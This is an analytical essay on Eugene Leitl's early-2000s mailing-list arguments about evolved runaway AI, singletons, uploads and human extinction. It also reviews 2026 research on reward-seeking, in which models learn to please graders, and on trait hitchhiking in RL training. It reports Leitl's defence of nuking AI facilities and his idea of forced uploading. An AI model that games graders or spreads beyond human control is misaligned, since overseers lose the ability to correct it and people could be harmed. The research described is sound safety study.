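In May 2002 Leitl described how a settled star system might end up. After a wave of pioneers and several later rounds of growth, "all the atoms are caught up in a food web" and the inhabitants use as much of the available energy as they can. The term "food web" implies that they get their matter from one another. He couldn't see what else they would do if more advanced physics was out of reach. He called this state of organisation "degenerate", which may mean that all mature systems would look much alike. If so, he had moved some way towards Yudkowsky,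 who had suggested in 1998 that every Singularity might behave identically as seen from outside.

### The objection to a singleton

A singleton could prevent all this competition, but Leitl disliked that idea even more. In June 2002 he called a singleton "an infinitely narrow bottleneck" that takes a lot of choice out of the world. In his own sequence the future also passes through one AI, but its descendants then diversify. A singleton with full control of the hardware could permanently prevent that.

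Leitl said he objected mainly to how a singleton would enforce its rules, whatever they were. An AI that controls the hardware can make breaking a rule physically impossible, and he considered "absolute control and absolute enforcement" evil no matter who exercised them. He also saw no good source for the rules. If the AI fixed them based on the current human consensus, society would stagnate, because it would lose the adaptability that makes informal agreements between people useful. If the AI kept consulting people, they would already be living under its decisions, and their answers would be subject to "pressure and drift".

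Yudkowsky replied that a Friendly AI need not be a singleton and could be weaker than most other agents or equal to them. The Sysop scenario, in which an AI does control the hardware, was a separate speculation that he regretted raising. It assumed both that such control was possible and that it was moral, and he thought Leitl was attacking only the second assumption. He said the AI would get its rules by learning how people form and improve their opinions, rather than by copying its programmers' current opinions, so its morality could keep developing.

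He also disputed the complaint about choice, saying that society and physics already restricted him more than a Friendly singleton would. If several powerful agents all had "root access" (full control of the underlying system), the social rules needed to keep them from harming each other could be harsher than anything a singleton would impose. He saw no moral difference between making a shooting impossible and threatening the gunman with prison, except that the threat causes more fear and pain. But he called tampering with people's thoughts "entirely evil".

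Yudkowsky's answer on the source of the rules was better than Leitl acknowledged, but his answer on the singleton was incomplete. He also said that a seed AI must be able to serve as a singleton if necessary, and that the AI should decide whether it is. Leitl pointed out that people who build an entity to make a decision have already made part of that decision themselves.

Leitl's position also had a difficulty. In 1998 he had told Yudkowsky that if evolution and singletons were incompatible, that was "the worse for the singletons", because uniform systems collapse. If he was right, a permanent despot was unlikely. He could reply that a singleton might do a lot of damage before it collapsed, but he never weighed one danger against the other.

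### Bostrom, Hendrycks and the question of domestication

Bostrom's 2004 paper starts from a fear very like Leitl's but reaches the opposite conclusion about singletons. In one of his scenarios, uploads copy themselves freely and outsource more and more of their mental abilities to specialised modules, because this is more efficient. Those who prefer to think for themselves lose out, and eventually nobody conscious may be left. In another, the survivors are conscious but do nothing except work. Bostrom said there was no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that evolution leads to such outcomes by default.

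If it does, he argued, only a singleton could stop it, because a singleton has no rivals to overtake it if it chooses kindness over efficiency. A single country could tax ruthless efficiency and subsidise play, but less scrupulous rivals would then outgrow it, and selection "would simply reemerge at a higher level".

Bostrom's singleton was also much looser than the one Leitl attacked. It could be a democratic world government, an alliance or even a widely shared moral code, as long as it could enforce its basic rules, and it could contain an ecology of different agents. In *What is a singleton?* (2006), Bostrom added that singletons can be good, bad or neutral. Leitl's complaint about absolute enforcement applies to only some of these arrangements. But Bostrom's reasoning is a problem for Leitl, because someone who expects harmful competition and rejects any authority over it has to find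 another way to limit it.

Bostrom also had a reason to doubt that a food web would last. Unlike plants and animals, advanced minds might be able to inspect each other and bind themselves permanently to an alliance. Competition among them could therefore end with a winning alliance that amounts to a singleton, the outcome Leitl wanted to avoid.

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would make AIs selfish even if no single AI pulled far ahead first. Boudry and Friederich summarise his case and reply to it in *The Selfish Machine?*. Hendrycks used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some kinds survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the difference. He argued that competing AI products meet all three. In his view, selection usually favours selfishness, and the special conditions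 that favour altruism, such as kinship, probably won't hold between advanced AIs and people.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the conditions but regard them as a bare minimum. Evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and several features make the evolution of AI less so. Developers borrow improvements from each other, which mixes the lines of descent. They can replace a whole design instead of altering it gradually. Above all, they choose variations with some idea of their effects. This makes the process more like animal domestication, in which breeders often select for docility. A competitive market needn't produce aggressive AIs if customers want obedient ones.

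The two philosophers also say that large designed leaps weaken natural selection, whether people or self-improving AIs make them. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's side of the 1998 argument, because an AI that designs its successors carefully isn't searching blindly. But the philosophers agree with Hendrycks that "feral" AIs, which reproduce by themselves without human supervision, could be a grave danger. Leitl's radiation begins when AIs go feral, so their reply to Hendrycks doesn't count against most of Leitl's scenario.

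### Selection inside training

Domestication can also have side effects. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, selecting them only for tameness. Within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) cite this experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* and show that something similar happens in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a language model produces answers, a grader scores them and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

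They describe it with the Price equation, which George Price devised in 1970 for natural selection:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

Here T is the average level of some trait, s is how strongly an answer shows it, and ω is the factor by which one training step changes that answer's probability. The first term measures selection, and is positive when answers that show the trait tend to become more likely, even if the grader doesn't assess the trait. The second term measures changes in how strongly each answer shows the trait, and is zero if that stays the same.

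In one experiment they trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which each question came with a user's hint. The grader rewarded correct answers and ignored the hint. The model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests if the training hints had been right at least half the time, but it didn't learn this habit if they had been right 25 per cent of the time or less. The example question has four options, so a hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess. The equation's estimates came within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means always following the hint.

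Soubki and colleagues use the equation to account for changes after they happen and don't claim to forecast them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attempts a forecast with a related formula from population genetics, in which a behaviour spreads in proportion to how common it already is, multiplied by its average advantage in reward. After fitting one constant on a single training run, the developers predicted reward gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from several organisations, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can remove the causes of bad traits.

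These researchers worry most about reward-seeking, where a model tries to please whatever grades it instead of doing the intended task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls it a "natural attractor" because pleasing the grader scores well under almost any reward. The researchers tested four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training, and found that later stages followed the grader's preferences more. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same test on the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect.

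Selecting for good traits can work as well. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) report in *Beneficial Trait RL* that OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction, and it then did better on several broader alignment tests. They reproduced the main results on one open model, though the effect was much weaker on others. This is encouraging for Molloy's plan to breed friendly AIs, at least while people choose the rewards. But Leitl's objection was about an AI that had begun to rewrite itself, and none of these experiments involves models that copy themselves or compete for hardware.

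## What did he think would happen to unenhanced humans, and what did he want done?

Leitl thought that unenhanced humans would probably die soon after a self-improving AI escaped, because its descendants would take over the matter, energy and space that people need to live. He wanted researchers to hold off building such an AI until most people had become uploads. In the autumn of 2000 he was willing to defend bombing laboratories that went ahead anyway.

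### Death as a side effect

In his May 2001 post to Damien Broderick, Leitl wrote that people might die "as a simple side effect of the new ecology's metabolism". The metabolism would be how the AIs and their machines got energy and materials. He gave no details, but people would starve if machines covered the farmland, or suffocate if machines changed the atmosphere to suit their operation, much as forest animals die when somebody builds a car park.

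He thought this had probably happened before, when life was starting and more successful chemical systems broke up others for parts. Leitl had used a similar comparison in February 1998, when list member Paul Hughes worried that the winners of a Singularity would make Hitler and Stalin look like playground bullies. Leitl asked whether Hughes felt like a monster for having made "the clay autoreplicators" impossible. (On one theory of the origin of life, the first things to copy themselves were clay crystals.) He preferred to call the winners "incomprehensible" rather than criminal.

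This account requires the AIs to keep growing until they need what people are using, but it doesn't require them to be hostile. In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted on 30 April 2001, Leitl said he did not care what the AIs wanted if they were powerful, were growing exponentially and had agendas of their own. He thought evolution would keep them growing, because the replicators that multiply most become the most common. In May 2002, he told Lee Corbin, another regular, that an evolved AI "will just feed and multiply".

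Corbin had imagined a single AI that spent its first minutes on the few metres of matter around it, and so posed little danger to anyone kilometres away. Leitl answered that there would be a population of AIs and that it would spread. Dust travels far on the wind, he said, and machines could scatter their seeds from hypersonic aircraft or missiles. Growth might be slow at first and then extremely fast.

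In July 1998 Leitl put the generation time of evolved digital species at around a microsecond or less, and thought they could rearrange the material world in minutes or hours. At a microsecond each, 3.6 billion generations fit into an hour, while our species has had roughly 10,000 in total. He concluded that humanity "doesn't have the ghost of a chance to adapt". Two years later, though, he said that testing a clever creature might take hours, so the microsecond figure can only apply to very simple programs.

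### The window of vulnerability

Leitl said in March 2002 that he was "not against AI per se" and considered it inevitable in the long run. He objected to anyone building a supercritical seed during the window of vulnerability, while large numbers of "slowtime" humans still depended on Earth's ecosystem. To close the window, people would have to think roughly as fast as their rivals and be able to live without the biosphere. An upload could in principle do both, since it needs electricity and spare parts but no food or air.

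On 1 October 2000 Leitl compared humanity to six billion eggs in a single basket, and called for cheap launches, portable ecologies and self-copying machines so that people could live in space. He thought space colonies would protect people quite well against gray goo and biological weapons, but conceded that a superintelligence could still reach them. He considered runaway AI the worse threat.

Samantha Atkins doubted that the window had a definite end. She thought people would stay vulnerable until everyone had a backup copy as secure as anyone could imagine. Leitl never offered a test for when the window had closed. This is a gap in his proposal, because his restrictions were supposed to be temporary and somebody would have to decide when to lift them.

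### From resignation to prevention

In February 1998 Leitl thought little could be done. He told Hughes that making the Singularity more benign "may well be a dream", and he doubted that the Extropians could make a major difference, though he invited them to prove him wrong. If disaster was unavoidable, he saw no use in being disturbed by it. His advice was to just "lay back, and think of England", since it would at least be over quickly.

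By late September 2000 Leitl was arguing for prevention. Brian Atkins told him the debate was pointless because there were no "Turing Police", the agency that polices AIs in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. In a passage that Atkins quoted on 2 October, Leitl answered that perhaps there should be. He said the "logics of it all" had driven him, an Extropian, to a position he "formerly wouldn't dream to hold".

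Two days later Leitl was still partly resigned, writing that people could at best delay a Singularity, not prevent it. He thought it would most likely happen a little after 2020, and would be surprised if it hadn't happened by 2050. But he now believed that the starting conditions affected how fast the early growth would be. If they didn't, he said, all anyone could do was sit back and watch. By 2002 he was saying that the best hope was to "dull the edge" so that more people could make it through.

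### Uploads before AI

On 28 September 2000, J. R. Molloy asked how Leitl would make sure that AIs stayed friendly. Leitl replied that he knew of no method. He said the only thing that might work, stressing "might", was for nobody to build AI with evolutionary algorithms until there were mature uploads. In the meantime, society should bring as many people as possible into the "higher-fitness regime", and only then lift the restriction. He did not believe people could give up dangerous technologies permanently, but he thought they could speed up some and hold back others.

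Uploads seemed safer to Leitl because they would start slowly, with "limited initial kinetics", and because they would start out human. An upload could enter the same self-improvement loop as an AI, but in a passage that Samantha Atkins quoted on 5 October, he assumed that compassion would survive at least the first few steps.

Unfortunately, he also thought uploads were much harder to make than AI. In May 2001 he said that the brain has no clean design that an engineer could extract and rewrite, so the first uploads would have to imitate it neuron by neuron. That would leave them power-hungry and many orders of magnitude behind a bred AI. A better encoding might describe the overall pattern of a brain's activity instead of every electrical spike, but nobody knew how to do this, and finding out would take a while.

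Even the neuron-by-neuron version required a great deal of biological knowledge. In October 2000 Leitl described several ways to get it. Researchers could image a brain down to its molecules and simulate it, which was beyond them at the time. They could scan it more coarsely and adjust the simulation until it matched experiments, or grow neurons in a dish and record their activity. Breeding an AI would let them skip most of this. Leitl therefore expected the reverse of his preferred order if nobody intervened, which is why he needed the brakes.

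Leitl didn't discuss a problem with his slow uploads. An upload that runs far more slowly than an AI is safer for everyone else, but it is poorly protected if an AI appears, even though it has escaped the biosphere. To match the AI's speed it has to become efficient, and by then it may be as dangerous as the AI. In December 1996 Leitl had predicted that streamlined designs would eventually overwhelm the "baroque, barnacle-encrusted natural ones" in the competition for computing power. By 2001 his answer was that uploads would change too, until nobody could tell them from AIs. That would remove the threat of extinction, but it leaves open how much of the original person would survive.

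### Those who stay behind

Leitl didn't expect everyone to upload. In the May 2001 post, he compared the process to a train that some people choose not to board, and that tears up the platform as it leaves, probably killing those still standing there.

He called this a tough choice and asked whether people who refused uploading were properly informed. One option was to respect their wishes. Another was to upload them by force, tell them what had happened, and give them a day or two to decide whether they liked it. Anyone who didn't could choose to end their life. He did not say which option he preferred. Forced uploading would let people judge from experience, but it overrides the choice they had already made, and death is a poor substitute for returning to their old lives. It is also hard to reconcile with his later objection to a singleton.

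In 2000 he hoped some uploads would look after "endangered species" such as the Amish. He was less hopeful in May 2001, when he warned that the first uploads might "grow impatient" with the dawdlers and go ahead without them. In that case, he wrote, "we're dead meat, too".

Hal Finney had already raised this problem on 4 October 2000. He quoted a scenario of Leitl's in which everyone willing to upload completes an "exodus", all restrictions end, and nobody knows what happens next. Finney asked why this would be safe, since one upload could still improve itself faster than the rest and leave them all at its mercy. He asked whether the idea was just that the race was fairer if many people started together. He also pointed out that most people found uploading repulsive, and that some might not be able to afford it.

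Leitl's point about slow starts is a partial answer. If all the uploads begin slowly and at about the same level, the other uploads have more time to notice a runaway and respond. But his plan ends with releasing the brakes, and he gave no reason why the leaders would stay level with each other after that.

### What he wanted to forbid

Leitl's proposals for ordinary regulation were fairly modest. On 3 October 2000 he said the state should leave AI research alone as long as nothing approached the threshold of a threat. He called the field "already ailing" and said it didn't need police watching programmers type. Above the threshold, he wanted the established methods for managing high-risk projects, with professionals writing their own rules where possible. Enforcement against people who ignored the rules would be "opressive, nasty, violent and responsible". He thought such enforcement would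 soon reach a point where it did more harm than good and provoked rebellion, and he didn't want to go that far.

In June 2002 Leitl put the threshold at all-purpose AI of about human level. Systems on the level of an insect or a small mammal seemed rather safe to him. The list of measures he wrote that March began with a ban on evolutionary AI experiments unless the computers were not connected to any network and the researchers followed a containment procedure. They would have to wipe every component before using it elsewhere. Samantha Atkins called this really insufficient. Leitl replied that absolute security was impossible, and that he only wanted fewer places where a runaway could start while people were vulnerable.

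Yudkowsky (2000), in *Eugene's nuclear threat*, quotes Leitl as saying "I would literally nuke individual facilities, if a convincing threat is present". Leitl compared himself to the Peacers in a Vernor Vinge novel, who suppress dangerous technology. Yudkowsky asked whether Leitl was so sure he knew better than the people who had built the AI, particularly if they had worked hard to make it friendly.

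Leitl then said, in a passage Yudkowsky quoted on 1 October, that if he was wrong there would be "a bunch of dead researchers who wouldn't listen", but if the researchers were wrong the dead would fill planets across millions of light years. Yudkowsky replied that Leitl's mistake would be deliberate murder, and that the same reasoning would let anyone kill people whose technology they distrusted. By that reasoning, he said, opponents of genetically modified crops could bomb Monsanto, and people who feared uploads could kill Leitl.

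Leitl replied that modified crops could never do damage on that scale. He wanted second, third and fourth opinions before anyone acted, and pointed out that waiting too long is also a decision. These are sensible points about emergencies in general. But his only answer on who would have the right to strike was that everybody is free to do as they like and "the question is rather whether they can". That doesn't meet Yudkowsky's objection, because it describes the free-for-all Yudkowsky was warning him about.

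A few days later he described the policy more mildly to Samantha Atkins, as a temporary "culling of the most dangerous branches" of research through legislation and the executive. He also said he would drop the more extreme options if they turned out to be stupid.

Yudkowsky's alternative was to trust the engineers, because he argued that a single group would create the decisive AI and that any system of coercion "only makes the situation worse". Robin Hanson noticed that a week earlier Yudkowsky had refused to trust a scheme to make public decisions through betting markets, because ordinary people can be emotional. Hanson saw no good reason to trust scientists so much more. By 2023 Yudkowsky had come to support force, arguing in *TIME* that the world must be willing to destroy AI training clusters by airstrike, as Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*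 reported.

Leitl doubted that friendliness research could replace restraint. Yudkowsky planned to watch an AI's goals as it developed, and to go ahead only after it had changed its own philosophy or design at least once without help and stayed friendly. Leitl thought the constraints would have to be "watertight", because most paths of growth through such unfamiliar territory were not friendly. He believed designers would also have to keep evolution out permanently, and he couldn't see how they would succeed.

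### Finney's list of assumptions

On 2 October 2000, Finney listed what would have to be true for an attempt to evolve an AI to end in human extinction. Leitl addressed these conditions in several posts, most of which weren't replies to Finney.

| Assumption | Finney's doubt | Leitl's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The method produces an AI at all | Decades of effort had not come close to human level | Evolution produced people without any intelligence to guide it |
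| Self-improvement doesn't stall | A smarter brain is more complex, so it may find itself harder to improve | He accepted that physics limits the rate of growth, but expected it to be fast anyway |
| The AI wants to wipe people out | It might be friendly, or find people useful | It doesn't have to want this, because death is a side effect |
| It succeeds | Intelligence is not omnipotence, and an AI has physical handicaps | Machines that copy and spread themselves soon overcome a slow start |
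| This would be bad | A far more conscious successor might not be entirely evil | He didn't want to die, or to see those close to him die |

His best answer was to the doubt about motive, since he assumed only indifference, which is a much weaker assumption than malice. He had no good answer to the possibility that self-improvement stalls.

Finney's list still leaves a serious risk. Leaving aside whether extinction would be bad, suppose each of the other four assumptions has an even chance of being true, given the ones before it. The chance of extinction is then one in sixteen, or about 6 per cent. If each assumption has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of extinction is 41 per cent. These numbers are illustrative and neither man used them, but either figure would justify a lot of caution.

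But Finney was mainly arguing that nobody should take "final actions" based on such uncertain forecasts. Leitl could reply that he would act only on a convincing threat, by which time some of the uncertainty would be gone. Evidence that an AI works doesn't show that it will kill everyone, though, and the further opinions he wanted would come from people with the same untested theories.

### Could anyone enforce it?

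Ames (2002) called limits on experiments "totally impractical", because millions of computers around the world could run them. He also thought that if the good guys held back, the bad guys would get there first. Corbin had similarly suggested that the winning team might be the one that saved time by leaving out protections for people. A ban could make this worse by stopping only the developers who obey it.

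Leitl replied to Corbin that an AI needs so much hardware that secret projects were "not likely to succeed while remaining clandestine". He also objected to the phrase "someone somewhere will do this", because it assumes that success is certain within the window and that nobody can intervene. This is a reasonable answer to Ames if the hardware threshold is high, but it is less convincing for government projects. When Rafal Smigrodzki suggested that an autocratic state could hide such a project, Leitl said only that he wasn't interested in "a bunch of geeks with workstations".

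Smigrodzki also asked how Leitl could be both so outraged by Yudkowsky's efforts and so dismissive of them. Leitl admitted that no current project was a threat. He was arguing against the ideas, which might motivate more capable people later.

Yudkowsky kept asking for something more basic. On 3 October 2000 he asked what Leitl would count as a "win", and where humanity would be once it had passed the tight spot with nanotechnology, AI and uploading all illegal. Leitl had said that day that he had "no silver bullet to offer". The question was partly unfair, since Leitl wanted to speed up uploading, and the exodus scenario that Finney quoted the next day is a sort of answer. But the scenario doesn't explain how people would safely reach the future it describes.

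Yudkowsky raised the main obstacle in late 1999, when he wrote that any technology able to upload someone would already have been able to build an AI for years. A July 1999 post in the thread *IA vs. AI* had made the point more rudely, with the joke that given enough computing power "even Eugene Leitl's genetic algorithm would Transcend". Leitl accepted that uploading and AI needed the same molecular circuitry.

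His own figures show how serious this is. At 600 kilobits per neuron, a brain of 86 billion neurons needs about 6.5 million gigabytes. He wanted a cubic foot of computronium for breeding experiments. At the density he gave for molecular circuitry, and one byte per cell, it would store about 28 million gigabytes, enough for four uploads. Real computronium would be denser, but even at a thousand times that density, a cubic foot would hold only about 4,400 people, and he wanted to move billions. Long before the exodus was complete, the hardware for breeding an AI would be widespread, and his argument that secret projects couldn't get enough of it would no longer hold.

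*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, a later essay, proposes keeping specialised AI chips in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If the hardware running Leitl's uploads were guarded in the same way, they would live on machines that somebody else controlled. He thought control of the hardware was "too important to be given away".
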